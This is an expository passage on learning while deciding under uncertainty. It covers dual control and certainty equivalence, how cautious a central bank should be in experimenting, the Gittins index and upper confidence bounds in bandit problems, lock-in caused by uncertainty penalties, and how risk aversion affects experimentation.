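There are problems in which acting on the current estimate is optimal even though the action affects what the decision maker learns. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, identify one class of them. An action u again produces θu plus noise, and the belief about θ is normal with mean m and variance P. Let J(m, P) be the expected future cost from that belief. As in the doctor's trial of the new drug, an action that lowers P also makes the next posterior mean random, with a variance equal to the reduction. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a smooth J, these two changes cancel at every belief exactly when

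∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m².

This is the heat equation. The left side is the reduction in future cost per unit of variance removed, and the right side is the added cost from a more variable estimate. If the two are equal, the decision maker has no reason to probe and can minimise the current cost alone.

Wang and colleagues also show that the functions that satisfy the equation are averages, over the posterior, of a cost that depends only on the true θ. Roughly, the future cost then depends on how the world is but not on what the decision maker will know about it. For J = m² + λP, information has no value at λ = 1. Unless the estimate is zero, a higher λ favours a larger action than the certainty-equivalent one, and a lower λ favours a smaller one.

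The result covers one step of planning at a time, and its condition is sufficient but not necessary. It also assumes that the certainty-equivalent action minimises the current cost, as it does if the loss is (u − θ)². Under Brainard's loss, the cautious action minimises the current cost instead, so the cautious rule would be optimal in his problem if information had no value.

The difference between the two sides of the equation still measures the value of a little information in his problem. With y* = v = 1 and one period left, the cautious rule has an expected loss of σ²/(b̂² + σ²), apart from noise. Substituting this for J gives a marginal value of

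(b̂² − σ²)²/(b̂² + σ²)³

per unit of variance removed. This is never negative, but it is zero when b̂ = σ, as in the table's example. That is why the prospect of a second period hardly changes the first action there. The first small amount of information is worth almost nothing, and only a larger amount, which moves her belief away from b̂ = σ, has much value. For a given σ, the marginal value is highest at b̂ = 0, exactly where the cautious rule produces no action at all.

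### Caution and probing in two-period simulations

The economists' and engineers' questions meet in Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*. A controller wants to keep a state x near zero for two periods. The state starts at zero and changes according to

next x = ax + bu + c + noise,

where the controller knows everything except b. In the first three cases, c = 3.5 pushes the state upward, and the prior for b has mean −0.5 and variance 0.5. The cost is half the sum of the squared states and of r times the squared actions. After the first period, the controller sees x and updates her belief about b.

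The best last action is given by the cautious rule with r added to the denominator. Bar-Shalom and Tse use this formula for every controller, so the controllers differ only in their first action. The cautious controller plans both actions as if the first would provide no information, then recalculates the second using the first action's result. To find the first action with the lowest average cost, they averaged the cost of each candidate over 10,000 simulated runs, drawing b from the prior.

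They also developed an approximate method that divides the expected cost of an action into three parts. The deterministic part is the cost if the estimates were exact. The caution part is the uncertainty that the controller cannot now remove, weighted by how much it would matter after the action. The probing part is the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, weighted in the same way. A more informative action can reduce this remaining uncertainty.

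In Case I, the deterministic part is lowest at a first action of 2.53. As the action gets larger, the probing part falls. The caution part rises, because a large input through a poorly known gain makes the next state hard to predict. The sum is lowest at 1.33. The true optimum, estimated by simulation, is 1.63, so the approximation made the controller too cautious.

| Case | Setting | First action: certainty-equivalent | First action: cautious | First action: best | Cost: certainty-equivalent | Cost: cautious | Cost: best |
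|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | c = 3.5, r = 1 | 2.53 | 1.71 | 1.63 | 18.16 | 17.24 | 17.23 |
| II | As I, but r = 0.2 | 5.30 | 2.69 | 2.46 | 17.18 | 12.53 | 12.50 |
| III | As II, with more noise | 5.30 | 2.69 | 2.85 | 18.47 | 14.55 | 14.54 |
| IV | As II, but estimated gain zero | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 24.10 | 24.10 | 17.60 |
| V | c = 1, a = 0.7 | 1.51 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 2.11 | 1.89 | 1.88 |
| VI | c = 1, a = 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
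| VII | As VI, with less noise and no cost for the first miss | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

In Case II, actions carry only a small penalty, and the certainty-equivalent controller's first action is about twice the best size. Its average loss is 17.18, against 12.53 for the cautious controller and 12.50 for the best first action. Caution alone therefore achieves about 99 percent of the possible reduction. The remaining difference is smaller than the standard error of either average, about 0.1. Using the same random draws for every action makes the comparison more reliable than those errors suggest, but choosing the best action from the simulated runs slightly biases the comparison in that action's favour.

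Case IV changes only the estimated gain, from −0.5 to zero. The action may still have a strong effect, but it is equally likely to push the state up or down. Both the certainty-equivalent and the cautious controller do nothing in the first period. They therefore learn nothing about b and do nothing in the second period either, which gives a loss of 24.10. A first action of 1.67 reduces the loss by 27 percent, to 17.60. By symmetry, an action of −1.67 would work equally well, because the purpose is to find out which direction works.

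Probing carries little penalty in Case VII because the first period's loss counts only the action itself, not the miss. The best first action is 0.85, larger than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent ones. In Cases I and II, the best first action is slightly smaller than the cautious one, probably because a controller who expects to know more in the second period can leave some of the action until then.

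Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximation has a cost of 12.65 in Case II, higher than that of the simple cautious rule, but in Case IV its cost is 18.70 and it achieves most of the benefit of probing. They conclude that no method is better in every case. They attribute the cautious rule's good results partly to the short horizon, which leaves only one later decision for information to improve, and partly to accidental learning. In every case but IV, the actions the cautious rule chooses for control are large enough to reveal something about b.

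### How much a central bank should experiment

Wieland (1998), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, computed optimal policies over an unlimited horizon for a central bank that aims to keep inflation at its target. In this model, inflation rises when unemployment is below a natural rate and falls when unemployment is above it. The bank does not know the natural rate or the size of the effect, but estimates them at 6 percent and half a point of inflation per year for each point of unemployment.

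If inflation is one point above target, a certainty-equivalent bank raises unemployment by two points and expects inflation to return to target within a year. A cautious bank makes 86 percent of that response if the estimated effect is 2.5 times its standard deviation, and 69 percent if it is 1.5 times. In one example with even greater uncertainty, the certainty-equivalent bank raises real interest rates by 4 points, while the cautious bank raises them by 2.1, after which inflation takes about four years to return to target.

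Part of that difference comes from the history of unemployment. The bank can predict inflation best when unemployment is close to its past average, because that is where the bank has the most experience. If the past average is below the estimated natural rate, a cautious bank keeps unemployment lower than it otherwise would. A cautious policy therefore stays near the action whose effects are most predictable, which may not be inaction or last period's policy.

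The optimal bank acts more boldly than the cautious one, because a larger change in unemployment makes future estimates more precise, but it is usually milder than the certainty-equivalent bank. But when uncertainty is high and inflation is close to target, the cautious bank would do almost nothing and so learn almost nothing, and the optimal bank responds even more strongly than the certainty-equivalent one. Under extreme uncertainty, it moves unemployment away from the estimated natural rate even when inflation is almost exactly on target, purely to learn.

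When inflation is far from target, the ordinary response already produces a lot of information, so deliberate experimentation adds less. The high-uncertainty exception also depends on patience. It appears with an annual discount factor of 0.95, but with a factor of 0.75 the optimal response stays well below the certainty-equivalent one.

Wieland also shows that, if the natural rate is constant, the bank eventually learns the truth under all three rules. Caution delays learning but does not stop it, because new shocks keep pushing inflation away from target and the bank keeps responding, so unemployment never settles at one level. Kaji and colleagues' advertising firm, by contrast, can settle on a wrong belief because nothing forces it to keep changing its campaigns.

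Experimentation may nevertheless bring only small gains. Svensson and Williams (2008), in *Optimal Monetary Policy under Uncertainty*, compare a central bank that never updates its beliefs, one that updates them but plans as if it would learn nothing more, and one that plans for its own learning. In one example, the effect of output on inflation is either 0.05 or 0.25, with a 2 percent chance of switching each period. Planning for learning lowers the total loss, which is more than 20, by only about 0.02. In another example, where the bank does not know how much inflation depends on expectations of the future, the gain is less than a millionth of a percent.

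Updating beliefs raises the loss in both examples, by roughly 0.3 to 0.7 in the first. Svensson and Williams suggest this is partly because households and firms learn from the same data, which makes their expectations more volatile and inflation harder to control. The optimal bank in the first example therefore acts less aggressively than the bank that ignores future learning, to slow learning. Svensson and Williams have generally found that learning helps in models where expectations of the future play no role. They present the small gains from experimentation as a preliminary finding that needs to be checked in more cases.

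These small gains are compatible with the 27 percent saving in Bar-Shalom and Tse's Case IV, where a controller who does not probe takes no action and so learns nothing. Svensson and Williams's bank, by contrast, already knows the direction of its effect, and shocks to inflation keep it active. Probing is most valuable when the action the decision maker would otherwise choose reveals little.

Their example with uncertain expectations also shows that uncertainty can call for stronger action even without experimentation. A bank that knows the current state, but not how it will change, responds more strongly than one facing a fixed average. Jefferson reports a similar conclusion from research on the persistence of inflation. One explanation is that today's gap from target carries over to tomorrow multiplied by an unknown number, so closing more of the gap today reduces tomorrow's variance. With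 an uncertain gain, by contrast, the variance rises with the size of the action.

### When others expect caution

A central bank's caution also affects the people whose behaviour it is trying to influence. In Dupraz and colleagues' main model, inflation depends partly on what the public expected it to be. The bank is unsure how strongly interest rates affect inflation, so it follows the cautious rule and makes only a fraction of the change it would make if it were certain.

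Suppose that fraction is three quarters and that a one-point rise in interest rates lowers inflation by one point on average. Suppose also that a shock calls for a one-point cut in interest rates to keep inflation on target. If the shock is a surprise, the bank cuts by 0.75 points and accepts inflation a quarter of a point below target. If the public saw the shock coming, it also expected the bank to do too little. Expected inflation then falls, which lowers actual inflation and makes a larger cut necessary. Inflation settles a third of a point below target. The required cut is then 4/3 points, and the bank makes three quarters of it, which is one point.

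The bank therefore cuts rates as much as a certainty-equivalent bank would and exposes itself to just as much uncertainty about the effect of the cuts, but it also misses its target. Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. It arises because the bank takes expectations as given when it chooses the interest rate. A bank that could commit in advance would respond fully to foreseen shocks and cautiously only to surprises.

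Appointing a less cautious central banker can help if the bank cannot commit. Dupraz and colleagues put a weight δ on the variance term, as in the rules above, and find that the best weight is below 1 unless every shock is a surprise. If the public foresees every shock, the best weight is zero. An added penalty moves the bank in the wrong direction. After a foreseen shock, the gap between inflation and its target is proportional to δ, so raising δ from 1 to 2 leaves inflation two thirds of a point below target instead of one third, even though the bank cuts interest rates by one point in both cases.

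## Choosing between a known option and an uncertain one

A central bank that is unsure of its policy's effect can make a smaller move, but the doctor has to prescribe one drug or the other. She faces a bandit problem, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, describes a player who faces several machines with unknown average payoffs. Each round she plays one machine and sees only what that machine pays. Thompson proposed the first strategy for such problems in 1933, with clinical trials in mind, and online advertisers now face the same problem when choosing which advertisement to show.

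### The Gittins index

In the 1970s John Gittins solved the problem exactly, at least for independent options and discounted rewards. Many researchers had long thought this impossible. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) retells Peter Whittle's story of an eminent researcher who, when told the problem had been solved, replied that it was not the kind of problem that can be solved. Gittins's method gives each uncertain option a number, equal to the sure payoff that would be just as attractive, and always chooses the option with the highest number.

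Scully and Terenin introduce the idea with closed boxes. The decision maker already has an open box worth 10. She can pay 1 to open box A, which contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, or pay 1 to open box B, which contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. She may open both, but she keeps the contents of only one box. The index of a closed box is the sure alternative G at which opening the box would bring no expected gain:

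E[max(v − G, 0)] = cost of opening,

where v is the content of the box. For A this gives (14 − G)/2 = 1, so G = 12. For B it gives (18 − G)/5 = 1, so G = 13. She should therefore open B first, and A only if B is empty. This plan is worth 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with A and 10 for stopping at once.

Box B has a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 7.2, while A has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 7. Every score of the form μ − kσ therefore ranks B below A, although the best plan is to open B first. A bad result from B does little harm, because the decision maker can fall back on the 10 she already has. The index depends on the high values of v that would change her choice, not on how far the low ones fall below G.

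In a bandit problem the decision maker receives a payoff every time she plays, so the Gittins index compares streams of payoffs. Suppose she can switch at any time to a fixed payment per round, which she then keeps forever. An option's Gittins index is the payment at which she is indifferent between switching now and playing the option at least once more. By Gittins's theorem, always playing the option with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward.

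This greatly simplifies the calculation. With ten options and a hundred possible beliefs about each, the Bellman equation must cover 100¹⁰ combinations of beliefs, while the index needs only a hundred numbers per option. The theorem assumes the options are independent, so playing one changes neither the others nor the beliefs about them. If the options are related, as chemically similar drugs are, the index rule may still work well, but Scully and Terenin stress that it is no longer optimal in general. The theorem also concerns expected reward, so it does not in general cover someone who penalises uncertainty.

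### A bonus for posterior uncertainty

The Gittins index is never below the posterior mean, because the decision maker can always play once and then stop. How far above the mean it lies depends on what she might learn and how long she can use it. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, works this out for normal beliefs. As the discount factor γ approaches one, the index approaches

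μ + Φ⁻¹(γ)σ,

where Φ⁻¹ is the same normal quantile as in the worst-tail average. A very patient risk-neutral decision maker therefore scores an option by adding posterior standard deviations to its mean, where the penalised policy subtracts them. She has no taste for uncertainty. If the option turns out badly she drops it after a few rounds, and if it turns out well she keeps it for a very long time.

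Russo's proof bounds the index from both sides. The upper bound assumes that a single play reveals θ exactly, so the decision maker plays once and continues only if θ exceeds the fixed payment. For the lower bound, she plays a set number of rounds, then either commits to the option or drops it. As γ approaches one, this number can grow slowly enough that any loss from these rounds becomes negligible, but fast enough that she learns θ almost exactly, so the two bounds converge.

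The limit overstates the bonus at ordinary levels of patience. If one play reveals θ, the exact index λ solves

λ = μ + (γ/(1 − γ)) E[max(θ − λ, 0)],

which gives the second row below.

| Discount factor γ | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus in Russo's limit formula, in units of σ | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Exact bonus if one play reveals θ, in units of σ | 0.90 | 1.72 | 2.44 |

The exact bonus is even smaller when payoffs are noisy, because each play reveals less. A myopic decision maker (γ = 0) uses the posterior mean with no bonus.

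Russo's formula connects the Gittins index with upper confidence bound methods, which score each option by the highest average payoff that is still plausible given the data and choose the option with the highest score. These methods grew out of a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins, who measured a policy by its regret for each possible true value of the payoffs, without averaging over a prior. They proved that any policy that performs well for every true value must play each inferior option a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds T. For normal payoffs with noise variance v² and an option whose mean is Δ below the best, the minimum is about 2v² log T/Δ² plays. If Δ is half the noise standard deviation, this is about 74 plays in 10,000 rounds, although the bound is exact only as T goes to infinity.

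Kaufmann proves that Bayes-UCB, a rule based on the posterior, achieves this minimum. In round t, it chooses the option with the highest posterior quantile at a level close to 1 − 1/t, so round 100 uses roughly the 99th percentile. The proof covers many common payoff distributions and any prior that allows every possible mean. For a normal posterior, the 99th percentile is μ + 2.33σ, while a penalised rule with k = 2.33 would rank the options by their 1st percentile, μ − 2.33σ.

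An upper confidence bound only approximates the risk-neutral Bayesian policy. Russo warns that it does not account for how noisy the payoffs are relative to the time available, so it can waste rounds on options the decision maker could not learn enough about to benefit.

*Variance Regularization in Sequential Bayesian Optimization* (Kim, 2020) separates reward from learning in a broader class of problems. It approximates the Bayesian dynamic programme by a single-stage problem with two terms. The myopic term ignores future learning. The variance term measures how much the solution will vary over the remaining horizon, and adds value only to actions that resolve statistical uncertainty. Kim proves that the approximation error shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of stages.

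It may seem odd to value variability, but a solution that is certain never to change cannot benefit from new data. As in the doctor's trial, the more posterior variance an observation removes, the further the estimate is likely to move. In the normal model, one play of an option removes

σ⁴/(σ² + v²)

from its posterior variance. With σ = 1, this is 0.5 if v = 1 but only about 0.01 if v = 10. A penalty of kσ is the same in both cases. The spread that earns a bonus is therefore the part that the decision maker can expect to remove, while the penalty applies to all of it. An uncertain option that teaches her almost nothing gets the full penalty and almost no bonus.

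### Ten rounds with a new option

Suppose a known option succeeds with probability 0.55, and a new option has an unknown success rate with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The decision maker has ten rounds and wants as many successes as possible. After w successes and l failures with the new option, the probability that it succeeds next time is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), which is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. *Reinforcement Learning* uses this formula in its Bellman equation for this kind of bandit.

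If she never tries the new option, she expects 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 successes. Suppose instead that she tries it once, keeps it for the other nine rounds if it succeeds, and otherwise returns to the known option. She then expects

0.5 + ½ × 9 × 2/3 + ½ × 9 × 0.55 = 5.975.

The trial lowers her expected successes by 0.05 in the first round and raises them by about 0.058 in each later round, so it would be worthwhile, though barely, even if there were only two rounds.

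| Policy | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| Never try the new option | 5.50 |
| Try once, keep it only after a success | 5.975 |
| Risk-neutral Bayesian policy | 6.09 |
| Always use the better option, knowing the true rate | 6.51 |

The risk-neutral Bayesian policy also tries the new option and drops it after an initial failure. It does a little better because it can still drop the new option later if the first try succeeds. With ten rounds left, it would try the new option even if the known option's success rate were nearly 0.70. This threshold falls to about 0.56 with two rounds left and to 0.50, the posterior mean, in the last round. The 90th percentile of the uniform prior is 0.90, so an upper confidence bound at that level would be much too optimistic for so short a horizon.

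A myopic rule without any penalty never tries the new option, because its mean of 0.50 is below the known option's 0.55. The prior standard deviation is 0.29, so a penalty of k standard deviations only lowers the new option's score further, to 0.50 − 0.29k. With or without the penalty, the decision maker gets 5.5 expected successes over ten rounds and learns nothing about the new option. If she instead adds 0.28 standard deviations to the mean, her myopic rule makes the same choices as the risk-neutral Bayesian policy in every situation it can reach except one, which arises only in the last round. This difference reduces her expected successes by less than 0.001.

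In this version, myopia alone is enough to prevent the trial. Lowering the known success rate to 0.45 isolates the effect of the penalty. A myopic decision maker without a penalty now starts with the new option and expects at least 5.525 successes. With any k above about 0.17, she chooses the known option instead and expects 4.5. A fairly small penalty therefore loses her more than one expected success over the ten trials, and because she never tries the new option, she sees no result that would lead her to reconsider.

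### When no horizon is long enough

Planning ahead does not always overcome the penalty. Suppose a new option pays either +1 every round or −1 every round, with equal probability, and the alternative pays 0. One trial reveals which it pays. Outcomes have no noise, so all the uncertainty is posterior uncertainty.

With T rounds, a decision maker who tries the new option and quits after a bad result ends with a total of either T or −1, each with probability 1/2. Her expected total is (T − 1)/2, which is 4.5 with ten rounds and 49.5 with a hundred. A risk-neutral decision maker tries the new option whenever she has more than one round.

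Now suppose she maximises the worst-tail average of her total reward. If the tail share q is 0.5 or less, the tail contains only the bad case, so trying scores −1 and not trying scores 0. If q is larger, the tail also includes some of the good case, and trying scores

[−0.5 + (q − 0.5)T]/q.

This is positive only if q exceeds 0.5 + 0.5/T, which is 0.55 with ten rounds and 0.505 with a hundred. If q is 0.5 or below, she refuses the trial however many rounds remain. At q = 0.5 with a million rounds, she gives up an expected gain of about 500,000 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

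At q = 0.5, learning the option's value in advance would be worth nothing to her, because it could improve only the better half of her outcomes. She would end with T or 0 instead of T or −1, but the average of the worst half would still be 0, which the known option already gives her.

The other scores also have a level of caution at which no horizon is long enough, for different reasons. The total reward has a standard deviation of (T + 1)/2, so μ − kσ favours the trial only if k is below (T − 1)/(T + 1). This limit is 0.82 with ten rounds and never reaches 1, because the standard deviation grows as fast as the mean. The entropic score favours the trial only if

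exp(λ) + exp(−λT) < 2,

which is impossible when λ is at least log 2, or about 0.69. Exponential utility has an upper limit, and at such a λ even an unlimited gain in the good case cannot make up for losing 1 in the bad one.

### How a penalty locks in ignorance

In both examples, the decision maker can learn about the new option only by choosing it. If she rejects it, her posterior for it stays the same. If the score of the known option does not change either, she faces the same comparison next round and makes the same choice. A penalty that fades as data accumulate does not help, because she gathers none. This is the bandit counterpart of turn-off in control, where a cautious controller's actions become too small for it to learn from. Results from other people's trials or a fall in the value of the known option would change the comparison.

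Lock-in can also occur when both options are uncertain. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews of two products and choose one. Each customer buys only once, so none gains from experimenting. A pessimistic customer scores a product by its average rating minus √(η/n), where n is the product's number of reviews and η measures her pessimism. Together, such customers act like one myopic decision maker who penalises uncertainty.

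Each product starts with N₀ reviews. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if N₀ is large enough relative to η, and the products are close enough in quality, the probability that no customer ever chooses the better product is at least of order 1/√N₀. This holds even if customers differ in how pessimistic they are. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of customers. Quadrupling the initial reviews only halves the lower bound on the probability of failure.

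The failure occurs only if the better product happens to start with unusually poor reviews and the worse product's average rating never falls far enough to make customers switch. Nobody then buys the better product, so it gets no new reviews to correct its rating. Meanwhile, the worse product accumulates reviews, which shrinks its uncertainty penalty and makes it look even better to pessimistic customers.

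Customers who go by the average rating alone face a lower bound of the same order, so this kind of lock-in can occur without a penalty. Mildly optimistic customers, who add √(η/n) to the average with a fixed η, can also settle on the worse product, although the probability falls exponentially as η rises. To keep the long-run loss small, η has to grow with the logarithm of the number of customers. If even a small fraction of customers are sufficiently optimistic, though, they try the better product often enough for the pessimists to learn about it from their reviews.

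### Choosing from data already collected

The argument for a bonus depends on the learner being able to use new information. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use upper confidence bounds when the learner collects its own data, and lower confidence bounds when it must choose a policy from a fixed set of past data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that an option with only a few observations can have the highest average by luck, and a learner that cannot collect more data cannot check whether this has happened. If it chooses the option with the highest lower bound, its possible loss depends only on how uncertain it is about the best option, not on how uncertain it is about the others.

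This guarantee applies to unfavourable cases and does not mean that the penalty raises average reward under a correct prior. The posterior mean already allows for lucky results, because a small sample moves it only part of the way from the prior mean towards the sample mean. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports that, on simulated problems drawn from the prior, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean earned more on average than subtracting a penalty first, as its theory predicts.

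Many decision makers start with past data and then collect more. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, consider a case where the learner has observed every option many times except one. If only one round remains, an upper confidence bound picks the unexplored option, even if several others are known to be good. A lower confidence bound avoids this, but it fails in long problems when the past data contain too few observations of the best option. Sentenac and colleagues design an algorithm that starts pessimistic and becomes more optimistic as it plays more rounds. They prove that it performs nearly as well as the better of the two methods at any point.

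### Avoiding risk without a penalty

A learning rule can also come to avoid variable options even when its objective doesn't penalise them. Epsilon-greedy, a simple exploration algorithm, picks an option at random with probability εₜ in round t, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff so far. In *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, Haupt and Narayanan (2026) study the case where εₜ falls to zero slowly enough that the algorithm keeps trying every option forever.

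Suppose one option always pays 0, while another pays a random amount that is symmetric around 0. Both have the same expected payoff, yet Haupt and Narayanan prove that the probability of choosing the sure option approaches one. When the risky option's observed average is above zero, the algorithm plays it nearly every round, and the new data soon pull the average back toward zero. When the average is below zero, the algorithm corrects it slowly because it plays the option only in random rounds. Over time, the observed average is therefore below zero in most rounds. With two options and a probability εₜ = 1/t of choosing at random in round t, an option that has the lower observed average at the start gets fewer than four random trials, on average, in the first thousand rounds.

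This bias comes from outcome noise, since a noiseless option cannot produce a misleading early result. It is also less permanent than the lock-in from a penalty, because the random trials never stop and the algorithm eventually favours whichever option has the higher mean. But this can take a long time. In one of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the algorithm still chose the sure option more than half the time after 1,000 rounds, although the risky one had the higher mean.

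One remedy is to give more weight to payoffs from options that the algorithm was unlikely to choose. Dividing each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing that option removes the bias with two options if there is enough random exploration, but it did not do so in a simulation with a third, inferior option. Dividing by the probability itself makes the estimates unbiased but leads the algorithm to prefer the risky option. The other remedy is to use an upper confidence bound, which adds ρ√(log t/n) to each option's average payoff, where n is the number of times the algorithm has played that option. If ρ is large enough, the algorithm chooses equally good options equally often in the long run. In simulations, ρ = 2 was large enough, but with ρ = 0.02 the algorithm still favoured the safer option.

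## When risk aversion leads to more experimentation

In the bandit examples so far, a decision maker who disliked uncertainty tried the new option less readily than a risk-neutral one, and sometimes never tried it. This is the usual pattern, but a more risk-averse decision maker may experiment more if she would otherwise take a larger risk later, or if she can learn without taking the risk herself.

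### Why risk aversion usually discourages trials

*Risk Aversion, Road Choice, and the One-Armed Bandit Problem* (Chancelier, De Lara and de Palma, 2007) considers a driver who chooses every day between a safe road and a random one. It compares a driver who knows the random road's travel time beforehand with one who has to take the road to find out, and with two cases in between. Their 2009 paper, *Risk aversion in expected intertemporal discounted utilities bandit problems*, reports that a person with a more concave utility function is more likely to choose the safe option.

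Risk aversion naturally reduces experimentation when the decision maker applies her utility function to her total reward and the known option gives a certain total. Any plan that includes a trial has an uncertain total, and the sure amount she would accept in its place falls as she becomes more risk-averse. The value of staying with the known option doesn't change. So if a risk-averse person prefers a plan with a trial to never trying, every less risk-averse person must prefer it too. This comparison includes the value of anything she might learn from the trial, because the plan can specify what to do after each result.

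Risk aversion leads to more experimentation only if utility applies to something other than total reward, or if the decision maker faces some risk even when she does not experiment.

### Small and frequent payments

Novák and Willems (2018) found a reversal of the first type in *A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion*. Keller had helped them set up the model and became a co-author of the journal version, Keller, Novák and Willems (2018).

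In their model, a known option makes payments of size s at random times, once a year on average. A new option is either good or bad. If it is good, it makes payments of size h at an average rate of a per year. If it is bad, it never pays. A single payment therefore proves that the new option is good, and the longer it goes without paying, the less likely it is to be good. The decision maker applies a utility function u to each payment separately, with u(0) = 0, and discounts the future at rate r.

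Her best policy is to use the new option as long as the probability p that it is good stays above a cutoff. Novák and Willems derive the cutoff, which is easiest to read as odds:

p/(1 − p) = r/(r + a) × 1/(a·u(h)/u(s) − 1).

The last factor gives the cutoff odds for someone who ignores the future. The factor r/(r + a) lowers them to allow for learning. Utility affects the cutoff only through the ratio u(h)/u(s). If h is larger than s, a more concave utility function lowers this ratio, which raises the cutoff and discourages trials. If h is smaller than s, a more concave function raises the ratio and lowers the cutoff, so the more risk-averse person keeps trying the new option after the less risk-averse person has given up. If h = s, both have the same cutoff.

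The reversal also requires a·h to exceed s. Otherwise, a risk-neutral person would not choose an option even if she knew it was good. With h below s, a good option must therefore pay more often than the known one.

Suppose the known option pays 4 once a year, and three possible new options would each pay a total of 8 a year if they were good. One person is risk-neutral and the other has utility √x. For each new option, the table gives the lowest probability of it being good at which each person would use it.

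| A good option pays | Risk-neutral, ignoring the future | √x, ignoring the future | Risk-neutral, r = 0.1 | √x, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 once a year | 50% | 71% | 8.3% | 18% |
| 4 twice a year | 50% | 50% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 eight times a year | 50% | 25% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Novák and Willems attribute the reversal partly to learning. A risk-averse person dislikes not knowing whether the option is good, but she can find out by using it, and she then faces less risk. They add that a risk-averse person prefers frequent modest payments to rare large ones.

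The formula supports only the second part of this explanation. The learning factor r/(r + a) doesn't depend on the utility function, and the reversal is already present in the columns where both people ignore the future. The decision maker in this model isn't averse to posterior uncertainty, because she adds up the utility of separate payments. A 50 percent chance of a good option is therefore worth exactly half as much to her as a certainly good one. Her risk aversion changes only how she compares one payment of 4 with several payments of 1.

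Chancelier and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this because, as Novák and Willems point out, it covers only the case where h exceeds s. The case with smaller payments cannot arise if the known option pays a fixed amount every round and the new one pays at most once a round, because a good new option must pay more than the known one to be worth choosing.

Novák and Willems show that the reversal also holds for a team whose members share their results, and in a version where bad options pay occasionally. They suggest it may affect websites that use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements, where information arrives quickly. Besides fast information, the reversal would require each payment from the new option to be smaller than a payment from the known one.

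Another of their examples is the choice between a salaried job and starting a business. Earlier studies disagree about whether risk-averse people are less likely to become entrepreneurs. If a successful business pays off rarely but in large amounts, their model gives the usual prediction that risk-averse people are less likely to start one. Their more widely useful warning is that choosing the riskier action in a setting with learning doesn't necessarily mean someone is less risk-averse.

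### Paying to find out first

The chance to learn can make a risk-averse person experiment more if she would otherwise take the risk without learning about it first. Suppose a firm can use a new process for up to two years. The process earns either 3 or −1 a year, with equal probability, and one year of use reveals which. The old process earns 0. The manager applies the entropic score, with risk aversion λ, to total earnings over both years.

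In the table below, the two-year index is the sure annual payment that the manager would find as attractive as trying the process for a year and then choosing whether to continue it or take the payment. The last column gives the most the manager would pay for a perfect forecast before deciding whether to try the process.

| λ | Score for one year alone | Two-year index | Most she would pay for a forecast |
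|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.31 | 0.69 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −0.65 | 0.35 |

The index falls steadily as the manager becomes more risk-averse, but the price she would pay for a forecast first rises and then falls. A risk-neutral manager would try the process anyway, so half the time the forecast saves her a loss of 1, which makes it worth 0.5. At λ = 0.5 she would still try the process, but the possible loss matters more to her, so she would pay almost twice as much for the forecast. At λ = 1 she would not try the process without a forecast, so the forecast could only bring her gains, which she values less as her aversion increases.

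Now suppose that, instead of a forecast, the manager can run a small pilot that costs 0.75 and gives the same information. A risk-neutral manager skips the pilot and uses the process at full scale. A moderately risk-averse manager, with λ = 0.25 or 0.5, runs the pilot first because the result reduces a risk she would otherwise take. A manager with λ = 1 or 2 neither runs the pilot nor uses the process.

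This holds only if the project is attractive enough to try without more information. *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* shows that, for a class of projects with zero or negative expected value, a risk-neutral person would pay at least as much for perfect information as a risk-averse one. If the process could run for only one year and earned either 1 or −3, a risk-neutral manager would pay 0.50 for the forecast, while a manager with λ = 0.5 would pay 0.44.

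### Anderson's experiments on ambiguity aversion

In a laboratory experiment, Anderson (2012) tested this combination of a low index and a high willingness to pay for information. He studied ambiguity aversion, which he defines as a distaste for uncertainty about the average quality of each option, so it is an aversion to posterior uncertainty rather than outcome noise. He shows that ambiguity-averse people have Gittins indexes below the optimal level, so they seem to undervalue what they could learn by trying an option. But they would pay more than ambiguity-neutral people to be told its true average, so they seem to overvalue information that someone else gives them.

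The participants faced six bandit problems with two options each. According to the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application*, which hosts demonstrations of the tasks, each option either paid or did not pay each round, and its average payoff was drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. In one version the participants chose between the options, and in another they bought information about them. Anderson elicited both a Gittins index and a willingness to pay for the true average. The participants' indexes were significantly below the optimal values, while the prices they would pay were significantly above optimal.

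The two measures are more informative together than alone. Someone who simply failed to see the use of information would report a low index, but would also offer to pay little to learn the true average.

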